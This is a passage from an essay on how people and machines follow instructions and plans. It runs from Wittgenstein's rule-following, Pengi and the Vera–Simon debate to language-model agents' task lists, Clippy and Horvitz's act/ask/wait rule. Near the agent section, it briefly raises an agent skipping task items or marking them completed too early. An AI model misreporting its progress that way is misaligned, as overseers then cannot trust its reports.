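His argument allows that some instructions are better than others. Clear definitions can help coders agree more often, which is why researchers write them. But two coders may agree because of what is in the folders or because they share assumptions about clinics, and the rate of agreement does not show which. Nearly forty years later, Olszewski, Macey and Lindstrom (2006), in *The practical work of coding*, still found little discussion of the incongruities they consider inevitable in coding.

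Suchman saw the same regress in the work of AI researchers trying to write down common sense. They decided ad hoc what to include, and had found no rules for choosing that did not depend on further ad hoc decisions.

### A dry napkin and a lucky pan

Adults fill the gaps in simple instructions so easily that the work is hard to see. It helps to watch people who cannot yet do it. Amerine and Bilmes (1988), in *Following instructions*, studied videotapes of a class of third-graders (about eight years old) doing science experiments from activity sheets. In one experiment, the children had to push a napkin into the bottom of a plastic tumbler, turn the tumbler upside down, plunge it straight down into a bowl of water, wait a second or two and lift it straight out. The trapped air should keep the napkin dry.

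Much of what the sheet specified made no difference. An adult would know that a soup can with a rag in it would work as well, even in a bathtub of orange juice. But the word "straight" mattered a great deal, and several children tipped the tumbler. The napkin tended to fall out, and some of them apparently tilted the tumbler under water to keep the napkin in place as they raised it. This was a sensible response to a problem the sheet did not cover, but it let the water in.

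The sheet did not explain what would happen to a tilted tumbler. Amerine and Bilmes argue that a reader needs to know this to understand "straight" here. People will say that a ball flew straight even if it was spinning, so the word does not always rule out a change of angle. Amerine and Bilmes therefore describe the children as having failed to follow the instruction as a competent adult would have understood it.

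The class had two identical pans of water. After one child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second, classmates began urging the next children to use the "luckier" one. The next child did so and succeeded. Two more children then raced for the lucky pan. The one who lost used the other pan and also succeeded, but the next pair both waited their turns for the lucky pan, and nobody used the other again. In a different experiment, a girl could not make a slip of paper rise by blowing across it, and a classmate suggested that she was holding it in the wrong hand.

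These were reasonable questions, since a child learning to bat might well be using the wrong hand. The instructions didn't mention pans or hands, and an adult would infer that neither mattered. But they also didn't mention licking the toothpick before writing in salt water, which several children did, removing the salt they needed to write with. To tell the harmless omissions from the damaging ones, the children had to understand how the experiment worked, which is what they were doing the experiment to learn.

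They also needed to recognise success. One activity involved sprinkling pepper on water and touching the surface with a soapy finger, which should send the pepper to the sides of the cup. Most of it moved there, but a few flakes sank. One child called this a success and another pointed out the sinking. After a remark from the teacher, the class agreed it had worked. A child then suggested scraps of paper instead, and most of the others expected this to fail. Again some pieces moved outwards and some sank, but this time the class decided the experiment had failed.

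When an experiment went wrong, the children assumed that the sheet had left something out, such as the right brand of soap, but never that it was wrong. Amerine and Bilmes conclude that the children were learning to turn instructions into action, and to explain failures without questioning the instructions, more than they were learning science. The study covers one classroom and gives no counts, so it cannot show how common these difficulties are. It is useful because it shows how much an adult reader adds to a sheet that looks complete.

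### What a shopping list leaves to the shopper

The napkin sheet gave steps, but many instructions give only a result. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists might be identical, but they have different uses. If both say "butter" and the man bought margarine, his mistake is in what he did, while the detective's is in what he wrote. John Searle later used the example to distinguish words that the world should match from words that should match the world.

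The man's list sets a standard for what he should end up with and leaves him to work out how to get it. Suchman quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden on some of what a person must know to buy a loaf of bread: which bakers are open that day, how to get to one, how customers and shopkeepers talk, and how to handle the money. Wittgenstein's book opens with a similar errand. A shopkeeper receives a slip marked "five red apples", looks up "red" on a colour chart and counts out the apples. When an imaginary questioner asks how the shopkeeper knows what to do with the word "five", Wittgenstein replies that he assumes the shopkeeper does know, and adds, "Explanations come to an end somewhere."

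Even the standard is incomplete. If the shop has no butter, the list does not settle whether the man should buy margarine, try another shop or go home without either. He can probably guess if he knows the butter is for a cake, and otherwise he can phone and ask.

### Whether rules need interpreting

Kripke's sceptic argues that because no interpretation of a rule is final, there is no fact about what a person meant. John McDowell replies that the sceptic makes a mistake Wittgenstein had already identified, which is to assume that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can separate right actions from wrong ones. If people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, the regress never starts. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, commentators on the *Investigations*, argued similarly that a rule and its correct applications are not separate things that need connecting, so a person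 who does not know that 1002 follows 1000 does not yet know the rule "add 2".

Wittgenstein's text supports them well. He points out that a doubt can be possible without anyone having it. People follow a signpost because they have been trained to react to it and because there is a custom of using signposts. He writes that the order "add 3" completely determines every step for people with the same training. Their reasons soon give out, and then they act without reasons, as he says of himself, "I obey the rule *blindly*."

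The word "blindly" troubles some critics. Boghossian argues that being guided by a rule involves inferring what it requires in the case at hand. But inferring is itself rule-following, so this inference would need another, and a new regress threatens. Crispin Wright concludes that in the most basic cases nothing guides us. Alexander Miller defends McDowell by arguing that someone trained in a practice can apply a rule they accept without first inferring what it requires. That stops the regress but doesn't explain how training enables people to apply a rule correctly in new cases.

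Two sociologists of science, David Bloor and Michael Lynch, had much the same dispute in the early 1990s. Bloor held that the statement of a rule does not settle its next application, so something social must. He concluded that sociologists can explain even why mathematicians agree. Lynch, drawing on Baker and Hacker, objected that Bloor had first separated the rule from the practice and then brought in society to reconnect them. He thought sociologists should describe how people follow rules in particular activities, as Garfinkel had. Bloor replied that pointing to the close tie between a rule and its applications does not explain the tie.

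### How much follows

People have drawn conclusions of very different strength from this material. The most modest is that every instruction leaves gaps. The arguments support this if "gap" means that the words alone fit more than one way of acting, but they don't show that readers are usually in doubt. Some gaps also matter more than others. The one in "add 2" is mainly of interest to philosophers, but somebody could lose a chapter because of the one in "delete all the old drafts". Writers of instructions therefore have good reason to choose their words carefully, even though they can never close every gap.

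It is safer to conclude that people fill the gaps in instructions with shared training, knowledge of how things behave and an idea of what the instruction is for than to conclude that shared practice alone fills them. The clinic coders did draw on a shared understanding of how clinics run. But the children who tipped the tumbler mostly lacked a piece of physics, which a child alone at the kitchen sink could discover by getting a napkin wet. Philosophers also disagree over how much people have to share. Claudine Verheggen, following Donald Davidson, argues that speakers must have communicated with somebody but need not mean by their words what a whole community means.

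The strongest conclusion is that there is no fact about whether somebody has complied apart from the practice. This could mean that compliance could not exist without a custom of following rules, just as checkmate could not exist if nobody had ever played a game. Wittgenstein argues for this when he says that obeying a rule cannot be something that only one person did, once. He adds that thinking one is obeying a rule is different from obeying it. This position is defensible but disputed.

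Neither Wittgenstein nor the studies support another possible reading, that an action complies because the community says so. When his imaginary questioner asks whether human agreement decides what is true, Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, and that what they say in it is true or false. He compares this with measuring. Measurement would not exist if people's results did not mostly agree, but they still have to measure a table to find out how long it is. In the classroom, cheering could not have kept a napkin dry. The children did, in effect, vote on the pepper and the paper, but they judged these two mixed results in opposite ways, which suggests they got at least one of them wrong.

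Boghossian and others have raised a further objection to the view that meaning is only agreement. The view replaces facts about meaning with conditions under which people may properly say that Jones means addition. But those conditions are themselves a rule, and the sceptic has already denied that there are facts about what any rule requires.

### Learning the practice from text

Wittgenstein's account of teaching gives some reason to think that a language model, which learns mainly from text people have written, could acquire the ability that the third-graders were still developing. He says he would teach a word like "same" by examples and practice, responding to the learner's attempts with "expressions of agreement, rejection, expectation, encouragement", and that in doing so he communicates no less than he knows himself. If that is right, the learner does not need some further inner thing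 that the examples only hint at. Developers train models to follow instructions in a way similar enough that we cannot simply use his argument to rule the models out.

The sceptic's quus argument doesn't show that machines in particular cannot mean addition, because it applies equally to people. A finite body of training text fits indefinitely many ways of continuing, and so do the finitely many examples a person learns from in childhood.

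A better reason for doubt is that text leaves out much of the practice. Clinic staff wrote their notes for colleagues who knew the clinic, and people seldom write down what their readers already know. For Wittgenstein, a language also includes the actions that go with it, and a model trained only on text has never held a tumbler. Still, people write about their mistakes, complain that somebody took them too literally and explain why an experiment failed. A model can learn from such accounts that tipping the tumbler lets water in. It could not learn from them that a particular napkin is now slipping. For that, it would need some access to the tumbler, as the copier's program needed access to its users.

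A model could therefore learn much of the practice from text, enough to read many instructions as a competent adult would. It would still be hard to know where its readings will differ from people's. The pupil passed every test up to 1000. Teachers can usually assume that a child who has done so will write 1002 next, because people react to examples and gestures in much the same ways. Developers have less reason to assume that a neural network will continue as a person would, because it may have found a different pattern that fits all the same examples. They can test it on unfamiliar cases, tell it how to read requests, or give it reasons along with the examples, but they then have to check how it extends those to further cases too.

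## Pengi and the dispute over planning in AI

In 1987 Phil Agre and David Chapman, graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a program called Pengi that played a video game without making a plan. Suchman had introduced both to ethnomethodology. In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) shares her view of plans and treats everyday activity as mostly improvised. Pengi turned the idea into a working program that defenders of planning could examine and criticize.

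### How Pengi chose a move

In the game, Pengo, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin and the bees can kick blocks, which slide in a straight line until they hit something. A bee kills the penguin by getting close enough, and the penguin kills a bee by sliding a block into it.

A planning program of the time would have given each bee a fixed name, such as BEE-34. Pengi instead registered things by their role in what it was doing, using categories such as "the-bee-I-am-chasing", which picked out different bees at different moments. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, call this deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words like "this" and "here". A single rule about the bee Pengi was chasing covered every bee in the game, and Pengi never had to work out which bee was which. However, such a category cannot show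 whether an approaching bee is the one the penguin escaped from earlier.

Pengi had a visual system, a simple system for moving the penguin, and a circuit between them that chose the moves. The visual system could find an object, keep a marker on it and check how it lined up with other objects. The circuit had no memory of its own, so its output depended only on its current input. If a block next to the penguin lined up with a bee and nothing stood between them, Pengi kicked the block. If such a block was nearby but not next to the penguin, Pengi moved the penguin towards it, since the bee might still be in line when the penguin got there.

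Agre and Chapman work through a harder case, in which no block lines up with the bee. The penguin can go to the left of one block, kick it to the right so that it stops directly above the bee against a second block, go round to the top of the first block, and kick it down. A planning program would construct a plan of these four steps. While carrying it out, the program would have to keep checking that the bee had not wandered off and that no other bee had moved the blocks.

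Pengi might make the same four moves, but it would choose each one as the game unfolded. The planning program makes the last kick because it has reached step four, while Pengi makes it because a block is now in line with a bee. If the bee has moved, Pengi responds to the new arrangement and has no failed plan to repair.

Pengi did act with some anticipation, and Agre and Chapman complain that another researcher described it as having none. Pengi made the first kick because it recognised an arrangement of blocks that would lead to a shot. But its designers had done some of the looking ahead themselves, by working out beforehand that this arrangement was useful. They report that Pengi played "a pretty decent game", and that it combined its routines in useful ways they had not expected. It also regularly did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it for.

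### A program or a set of directions

Agre and Chapman thought that Pengi might need a plan if the game became harder, and asked what using one would involve. They distinguished two views of plans. On the plan-as-program view, an intelligent planner writes out the steps, and an "executive" with no intelligence of its own carries them out as a computer runs a program. On the plan-as-communication view, using a plan is like following instructions in ordinary language, and the user has to work out what they mean in the current situation.

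They give several reasons to doubt the first view. Constructing a guaranteed plan quickly comes to require too much computation as the description of the world becomes more realistic. The world also changes while the plan is running. When somebody goes to the kitchen for a pen, a planner can prepare for a closed door, but it is less likely to prepare for a pen lying on a desk just outside. An executive that carries out the plan mechanically would walk past that pen. It also needs every detail spelled out and some way to tell which object in front of it the plan refers to. That is easy if every object has a bar code, but not with luggage at an airport.

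One response was to let the planner make a new plan whenever the executive got into trouble. Agre and Chapman compared this to changing direction only after the car hits something. They wanted an executive that understood what it was doing well enough to use the plan sensibly from the start.

Their main example is a set of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions were to turn left out of the door, go to the end of the street, cross Essex, go left up the hill and take the first right. Three people who did not know the area all found the station. The directions omitted the lack of a sign for Essex Street at that corner and a fence that forced people to go right for a short way before going left. "The hill" was clear because a person standing at that corner could see only one. People following the directions were also expected to leave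 the route if the street was full of slush.

Agre and Chapman also videotaped pairs of people playing cooperative video games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left at once. The listener might first have to reach a doorway, or kill a monster behind a door on the right. One player went past the turning to collect an energy pod and then came back. If the only possible turn was to the right, the listener might assume the speaker had confused left with right. The speakers did not think anyone had disobeyed them. In another game, a player pointed to an imaginary line on the screen and told the other not to go below it. Later both went below it, although nobody had withdrawn the instruction, because they understood that it was time to attack the monsters there.

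These cases show how much a plan can leave to a capable reader, but not how to build such a reader. Agre and Chapman had a program that played without plans and had observed people using plans, and they described the technical questions between the two as ill-defined. They suggested that people follow their own plans much as they follow somebody else's, but both cases involve one person instructing another.

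### A table that would not fit in the head

In 1989 the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg published an article in *AI Magazine* objecting mainly to Marcel Schoppers's idea of a "universal plan", which specifies in advance what to do in every possible situation. Ginsberg counted Pengi as an approximate universal plan because it too went from what it sensed to an action without planning in between.

In a simplified version of the argument, a machine has n sensors that each report yes or no, and it must choose between two actions. A universal plan is a table that lists an action for each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of readings. Ten sensors give 1,024 combinations, and fifty give more than a million billion. A more compact notation does not help in general, because there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible tables, and a description k bits long can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them. Most tables therefore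 need about 2ⁿ bits in any notation.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it applies to Pengi. The mathematics concerns arbitrary tables, in which knowing the right action for one situation does not help with another. The same argument would prove vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure, so many combinations of readings never occur and many others call for the same action. Pengi's visual system also kept the positions of its markers from one moment to the next, so identical readings did not always produce the same action.

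Ginsberg had suggested that such systems ought to fail at stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman counts about 10⁵⁶ configurations with 45 blocks. In a day, he wrote Blockhead, a program that solved a more general version of the problem by copying any stack he gave it. The circuit that chose its actions had just 152 logic gates.

Blockhead used five visual markers. It put one on the bottom block of the stack it was copying and used a second marker to find another block with the same letter. It moved a third marker up from that block to check whether anything was on top. If so, it moved the top block to the table and checked again. A fourth marker stayed on the table, and the fifth recorded how far Blockhead had built the new stack. Once the block was clear, Blockhead put it in place, moved up to the next letter and repeated the process. It did not need to track which blocks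 it had moved to the table, so it could treat a vast number of configurations as the same.

This answers the general form of the objection well, but it does not show that every task can be simplified in the same way. Blockhead could put unwanted blocks on the table without thinking ahead because they did no harm there. If the table had little room, a careless move might get in the way of a later one. Chapman also gave Blockhead direct access to the computer's record of the blocks, so it didn't have to recognise them in an image. He admits that Pengi did not improve with practice and failed in some new situations, though he considers these faults of the program rather than of the approach.

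Chapman was less persuasive in dismissing hybrids of a classical planner and a fast-reacting system, which he said combined the worst features of both. Other researchers were already building such hybrids, and some of them worked.

### Vera and Simon's defence

The journal *Cognitive Science* published the best-known exchange on these questions in 1993. In the opening article, *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) of Carnegie Mellon University defend the view that intelligence depends on symbols. Herbert Simon was one of the founders of AI. They define a symbol as a pattern that stands for something, whether or not anyone is conscious of it. A symbol system turns what it senses into symbols, stores and compares them, and uses other symbols to direct its actions.

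Pengi fits this definition. Its designers had said it did not use symbols in the traditional sense, because "the-bee-I-am-chasing" did not name one particular bee. Vera and Simon reply that by this reasoning "that bee" and "she" would not be symbols in English either. They also point out that the markers in Blockhead were inside the program, since nobody had attached anything to the blocks.

They next argue that symbolic programs could already respond to changing surroundings. They show this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. One program reduces the problem to smaller versions of itself and keeps a list of unfinished goals. It can generate every move without checking the pegs, but if somebody moves a disk, it is in "deep and incurable trouble".

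The other program looks for the largest disk that has not reached its destination. If it cannot move that disk, it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the other peg. It repeats this until it finds a legal move, then makes the move and looks again. It keeps no list of goals and can resume after an interruption or start from any arrangement. Vera and Simon say that this program meets the criteria for situated action and is obviously symbolic. They add that people new to the puzzle often use something like it, then tend to plan in larger units as they become more skilled. This counts against the view that planning is mainly for beginners.

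Vera and Simon also describe larger systems. Navlab, a robot vehicle, had driven half a mile through a suburb at 8 to 10 miles an hour, including three intersections. In one version, a neural network steered along the road, but it could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, so a program with a map made that decision. Phoenix fought simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers had reflexes that moved them away from the flames within seconds, while another part of the system made plans that took hours to carry out. When a bulldozer had to flee, Phoenix revised the plan. They argue that Pengi had an easier task because it controlled only one penguin and could see the whole board.

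Vera and Simon focus their criticism of Suchman on a passage about running rapids in a canoe. She had written that people plan a route beforehand but effectively abandon the plan when they have to handle the currents. Vera and Simon reply that a canoeist likely to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. A good plan gives a broad route and ways of getting back to it, and it reduces the number of emergencies. They say most plans are strategies that make each action depend on what the person finds at the time.

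Vera and Simon do not reject Suchman's work on machines. She had urged designers to study how people use computers, and they "heartily endorse" the same demand when other critics of AI make it. They consider such concerns complementary to research on how people think, but they deny that studying people in real situations requires cognitive scientists to give up symbols.

### What the replies disputed

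The journal printed four replies. Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993) restated her position that plans are resources for action and do not control it. Duguid later wrote that Vera and Simon had misread her as offering situated action as an alternative to planning, which allowed them to defend plans without answering her argument. The canoe passage partly supports him, because Suchman also says there that the plan's purpose is to get the canoeist into the best position to use their skills, which is close to what Vera and Simon say a plan is for. They noticed her qualification but called the discussion contradictory. Her description of abandoning the plan gave them some excuse, since a person who abandons a plan is not using it as a resource.

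William Clancey, who had worked on expert systems, made the most detailed argument about what happens inside a person. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, accuses Vera and Simon of confusing the symbols that people write and read with structures in the brain. They had said that DNA represents information symbolically. Clancey answers that a biologist can read a DNA sequence as a code, but the organism that carries it does not. Similarly, a scientist may describe a driver with the rule "if the road curves left, turn left", and the rule may predict what the driver does without being stored in the driver's brain.

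Clancey adds that a definition of "symbol system" that covers vending machines, cats and people does not help anyone design a better robot. He accepts that people plan, imagine things and talk silently to themselves. He proposes that the brain forms new patterns of coordination between seeing and moving as a person acts, and he draws on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman for a theory of how this happens. Because this is a claim about neurons, recordings of people at a photocopier can neither confirm nor refute it.

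Vera and Simon discussed a well-known case in which a person needed three-quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. Instead of multiplying the fractions, the person measured half a cup, spread it into a circle and removed a quarter. Vera and Simon thought this showed a problem in applying school arithmetic and had no bearing on whether thought is symbolic. James Greeno and Joyce Moore, who came to the debate from research on learning, argue in *Situativity and Symbols* (1993) that the basic thing to study is the interaction between people and their surroundings. On this view, symbols matter in many of these interactions but are only one part of the situation.

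In *The Symbolic Worldview*, Agre (1993) objected to Vera and Simon's translation of their opponents' ideas into their own vocabulary. In his thesis, he had made a similar complaint about Miller, Galanter and Pribram, whose idea of a plan could be stretched to cover anything people do. Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol is almost as elastic. In a footnote, they say that even Navlab's neural network is probably symbolic, but give no argument.

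### Mechanisms and conduct

Part of this dispute was about what a machine or a brain must contain to act sensibly. Researchers can make progress on that question by building systems and seeing where they fail. Pengi showed that a program could pursue goals in a fast-changing game without storing a sequence of future actions. Navlab and Phoenix showed that stored maps and plans are useful when the goal is out of sight or several machines have to meet. These results are compatible. The argument over whether Pengi really used symbols added little, because the answer depends on how "symbol" is defined, and it is hard to imagine a working computer program that would not use symbols by Vera and Simon's definition.

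Suchman mainly wanted to describe human conduct. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi cannot establish how people use plans or understand each other, even if it makes the same moves as a person, and her recordings could not establish whether the brain uses symbols. Vera and Simon were right that the two inquiries can coexist, but the copier's designers had combined them by using a theory of how action is produced to interpret what users were doing. Suchman's criticism of that step holds whichever theory of the brain is correct.

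### The task list inside an agent

Language-model agents offer a new test because they write plans in ordinary language and then act on them. A typical coding agent of 2025 or 2026 works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and the record of earlier steps, then writes a call to a tool, such as a command to run tests. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before choosing the next step. For a longer job, the agent often begins with a task list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can mark each item as pending, in progress or completed, and can add or change items when a result is unexpected.

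This task list affects the model's actions only because the model reads it along with everything else. Software does not execute it as Shakey's software executed a STRIPS plan. An item might be "fix the login error", and the model still has to find the relevant file, work out what is wrong and decide when the error is fixed. In *Writing and Representation*, Agre's (1988) prototype of a representation was a sheet of English instructions in the reader's hand, which the task list closely resembles.

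Experiments suggest that writing down goals helps. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tested a language model on household tasks in a text-based game, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. The model either issued only actions or could also write notes between them, dividing the task into smaller goals and keeping track of them. In 134 test games, using the best set of examples for each condition, the model succeeded 71% of the time with notes and 45% without them. The action-only version often lost track of what it had done. Unlike Pengi, the model could not see the whole game environment at once, so it had more to gain from a written record.

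Revising the plan during the task also helps. In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used one model to write a plan for a task on a website and another to carry it out. The system completed about 44% of 165 tasks when the planner wrote the plan once at the start, and about 54% when it revised the plan after every action. This fits the view, shared by Suchman and by Vera and Simon, that a plan made in advance needs information from the situation.

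In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał, Cook and colleagues (2025) studied agents in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Agents that planned before some actions did better than agents that planned before every action or never planned. The researchers then trained agents to decide when to plan. These agents achieved more when people steered them with written plans than they did alone. The results are evidence against the strongest reading of Suchman, that plans have almost no role during action, if that reading is taken as a general claim about purposeful systems.

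These results support Vera and Simon's view of the value of planning over Chapman's 1989 view, but they support Agre and Chapman's account of what a plan is. Agre and Chapman had said that a plan could be short if its user was as capable as its maker, and in many agents the same model makes and uses the plan. When an agent writes a script, however, for example to rename a thousand files, the computer runs each line exactly as written, and the model exercises no further judgement until it sees the result. The same agent can therefore use a plan as a communication at one step and as a program at the next.

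The difference matters to anyone reading the list to learn what the agent will do. A script fixes the actions, though it may do something its writer did not foresee. With a task list, the model decides what each item requires, and nothing in the list prevents it from skipping an item or marking it completed too early. Clancey's warning about descriptions also applies here. The list is text that the model writes and reads, and it need not describe how the neural network arrives at its next action.

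## Microsoft's Office Assistant and the choice between acting, asking and waiting

An agent that works out what "fix the login error" requires can get it wrong, so its designers must decide when it should act and when it should ask the user. Designers of office software faced the same choice in the 1990s. Their programs could track what a person typed and clicked, guess what the person wanted, and offer to do it. Some researchers thought most software would eventually work this way, while others thought programs should leave the initiative with the user.

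### Sliders or assistants

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated this question at two conferences in 1997. A magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect of each action at once and can reverse it. Maes built interface agents, programs that learn users' habits and act on their behalf, often while they are doing something else.

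Shneiderman's best argument was that people notice things nobody thought to look for. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by how many days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. Some points formed unexpected yellow lines. His team suspected a bug, but when they clicked on the points, they found that the offenders all came from one county, had arrived on the same day and faced the same drugs charge. It is hard to see how anyone could have programmed an agent to look for that. He also thought that people who can predict and control what a program does will take responsibility for the result, whereas talk of intelligent agents makes the computer seem responsible.

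Maes argued that people have too much to do. The World Wide Web changes constantly, most of its users have no training, and nobody can keep track of everything that might interest them. Better controls do not help somebody who would rather not do the task at all. She said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it. One of her group's systems let a student have an agent haggle over the sale of a second-hand CD. The student could tell it to ask for $12, go no lower than $9, and hold out on the price until two months were nearly up.

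Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title suggests. Maes said that an agent complements a good interface, and that users must understand what it does and be able to take back control. Shneiderman said he might have written her last slide himself. He conceded "half a point" about programs that adapt to their users, provided the adaptation is hidden, like a car engine adjusting itself, and the behaviour the user sees stays predictable. Maes accepted that the most successful agents so far were almost invisible. She added that they had been working on different problems, since his users were mostly professionals with well-organised data, while hers were untrained people on the Web, where a wrong suggestion did little harm.

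During the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using it to photograph them, and nearly all the pictures came out blurred because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman concluded that people need some knowledge of an agent to use it well. This was also a small asymmetry of access, because Wexelblat could see the speakers but had no sign that the camera was measuring the distance to the poster.

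In *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT*, Suchman compares the ideal software agent to Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who brings the tea exactly as his employer likes it before anyone asks. She finds a tension between wanting an agent to act independently and wanting it to do exactly what one wants, because the more freely it can act, the less people can count on the result.

### Guessing goals from clicks and pauses

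In 1993, Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research began work on a program that would infer users' needs from their actions. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) gives the fullest account. Before building their models, the researchers tested how well people could do the job. They told volunteers working on tasks in the spreadsheet program Excel that an experimental help system would follow their work and sometimes offer advice. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who could see the volunteer's screen but did not know what the tasks were.

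This put a human expert in roughly the position of the copier's help system, watching through what the researchers, like Suchman, called a "keyhole". The experts could identify users' goals, but they found it difficult, were usually unsure, and sometimes understood only after a period of confusion. Their mistakes were also hard to detect, because volunteers took even bad advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed correctly, and gave more advice of the same kind.

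The study provides a comparison that Suchman's lacked, although the paper gives no counts. The experts had a person's full ability to interpret behaviour and no commitment to a six-step plan, but they still misled people when they could see only the screen. This suggests that limited access can cause this sort of trouble by itself. With practice, the experts improved, offering advice less often and starting to phrase it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). This shows the user what the adviser has assumed, so the user can tell when the advice does not apply.

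Lumière used a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities by probabilities, to guess what users needed. The evidence included signs such as searching through several menus, undoing an action or pausing after a burst of activity. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a user may pause because they are stuck or because something unrelated has distracted them.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a user would welcome help at 20 moments out of 100, and pauses at 60% of those moments and at 20% of the others. That makes 12 pauses when the user wants help and 16 when the user does not, so a pause raises the probability that help is welcome from 20% to 12/28, or 43%. Now suppose the user's telephone keeps ringing, so the user pauses at 40% of the moments when help is not wanted. That makes 32 pauses when the user does not want help, and a pause now raises the probability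 only to 12/44, or 27%.

The team also had to decide what counted as an action. Excel did not report users' behaviour in a useful form, so the researchers worked with its developers on a special version that did. They wrote definitions for grouping streams of clicks and keystrokes into events such as "menu surfing", and treated older events as weaker evidence of what the user wanted now.

The Excel prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. In one demonstration, the program opened a small window with suggestions after a user searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a brief apology. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz describes a "volume control" on the window, a slider that users could move to make the program interrupt them more or less often.

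### What reached the Office Assistant

Microsoft released Office 97 in January 1997 with an animated Office Assistant. Users could choose between several characters, of which the best known is Clippy, a paper clip. People often remember Clippy as Lumière turned into a product, a program that calculated what users wanted and kept getting it wrong. The abstract of the 1998 paper gives some support to this, since it calls the Lumière prototypes the basis for the Office Assistant. Microsoft's web page for *The Lumiere Project* is more careful and calls them the basis for "components of" it. The body of the paper shows how much the product left out:

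| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals covered | About 40 kinds of problem | Up to thousands in each application, in less depth |
| The user's experience | A stored profile of what the user had shown they could do | Not considered |
| The user's actions | Patterns built up over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with the evidence from actions | Analysed separately from actions |
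| When inferred help appeared | On request, or when the user seemed likely enough to want it | Only on request |

The last row matters most for Clippy's reputation. Lumière could estimate whether a user would welcome an interruption, but Office 97 did not use that estimate. Horvitz explains that the Office team added relatively simple rules that brought the character forward with tips. The researchers worried when they heard of this plan because they expected the tips to distract people. They hoped later versions would use their method, with windows that users could ignore without having to dismiss.

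The common account is therefore right about the help that users asked for but wrong about the interruptions. Horvitz has an interest in this version because it clears the research of blame. But in 1998, when the researchers were still working closely with the Office division, their paper had already reported that the Assistant showed its inferences only on request.

The cartoon character may have been a problem as well as the interruptions, and an account on the website of the technology writer Siegler emphasizes the character more. Microsoft was impressed by research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford, which showed that people attribute human qualities to computers, and the company concluded that software should seem more human. Its first attempt, a Windows add-on called Microsoft Bob, flopped, and Office users did not want help from cartoon characters either. The research did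 not imply that they would want it. If people respond to software as they do to other people, they may well think it rude when a character keeps interrupting them.

Neither explanation is based on a study of what annoyed users, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Lack of testing was probably not the cause, because Microsoft ran more than 25,000 hours of usability studies for Office 97. Clippy's failure also does not show that Lumière's interruptions would have failed, since Office users never saw them.

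### A rule for stepping in

Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* gives a general rule for when a program should step in. It cites the debate between Shneiderman and Maes and tries to combine their approaches. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program may take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program he first trained on about 1,000 email messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut read whichever message the user had open and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then act by filling in an appointment for the user to check, ask whether the user wanted one, or wait.

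Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the user has the goal in question, and let u be the value to the user of each possible outcome. The expected value of each option is:

act = p·u(act, goal) + (1 − p)·u(act, no goal)

ask = p·u(ask, goal) + (1 − p)·u(ask, no goal)

wait = p·u(wait, goal) + (1 − p)·u(wait, no goal)

The program chooses whichever is highest. Horvitz leaves the values to designers and users, so the ones below are invented for illustration:

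| | The user has the goal | The user does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the user wants an appointment, asking is worth a little less than acting because the user has to answer. If not, a question is less of a nuisance than an unwanted appointment. With these values, and with p as the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth p, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.2p, and waiting is worth 0.8 − 0.4p. Waiting and asking are worth the same when p is one third, and asking and acting are worth the same when p is 0.75, so the program should wait below one third, act above 0.75, and ask in between. At 0.5, for example, acting is worth 0.5, waiting 0.6 and asking 0.7.

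The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else, a needless question might be worth only 0.2 instead of 0.6. With the other values unchanged, asking is then never the best option, and the program should wait below a threshold of 0.57 and act above it.

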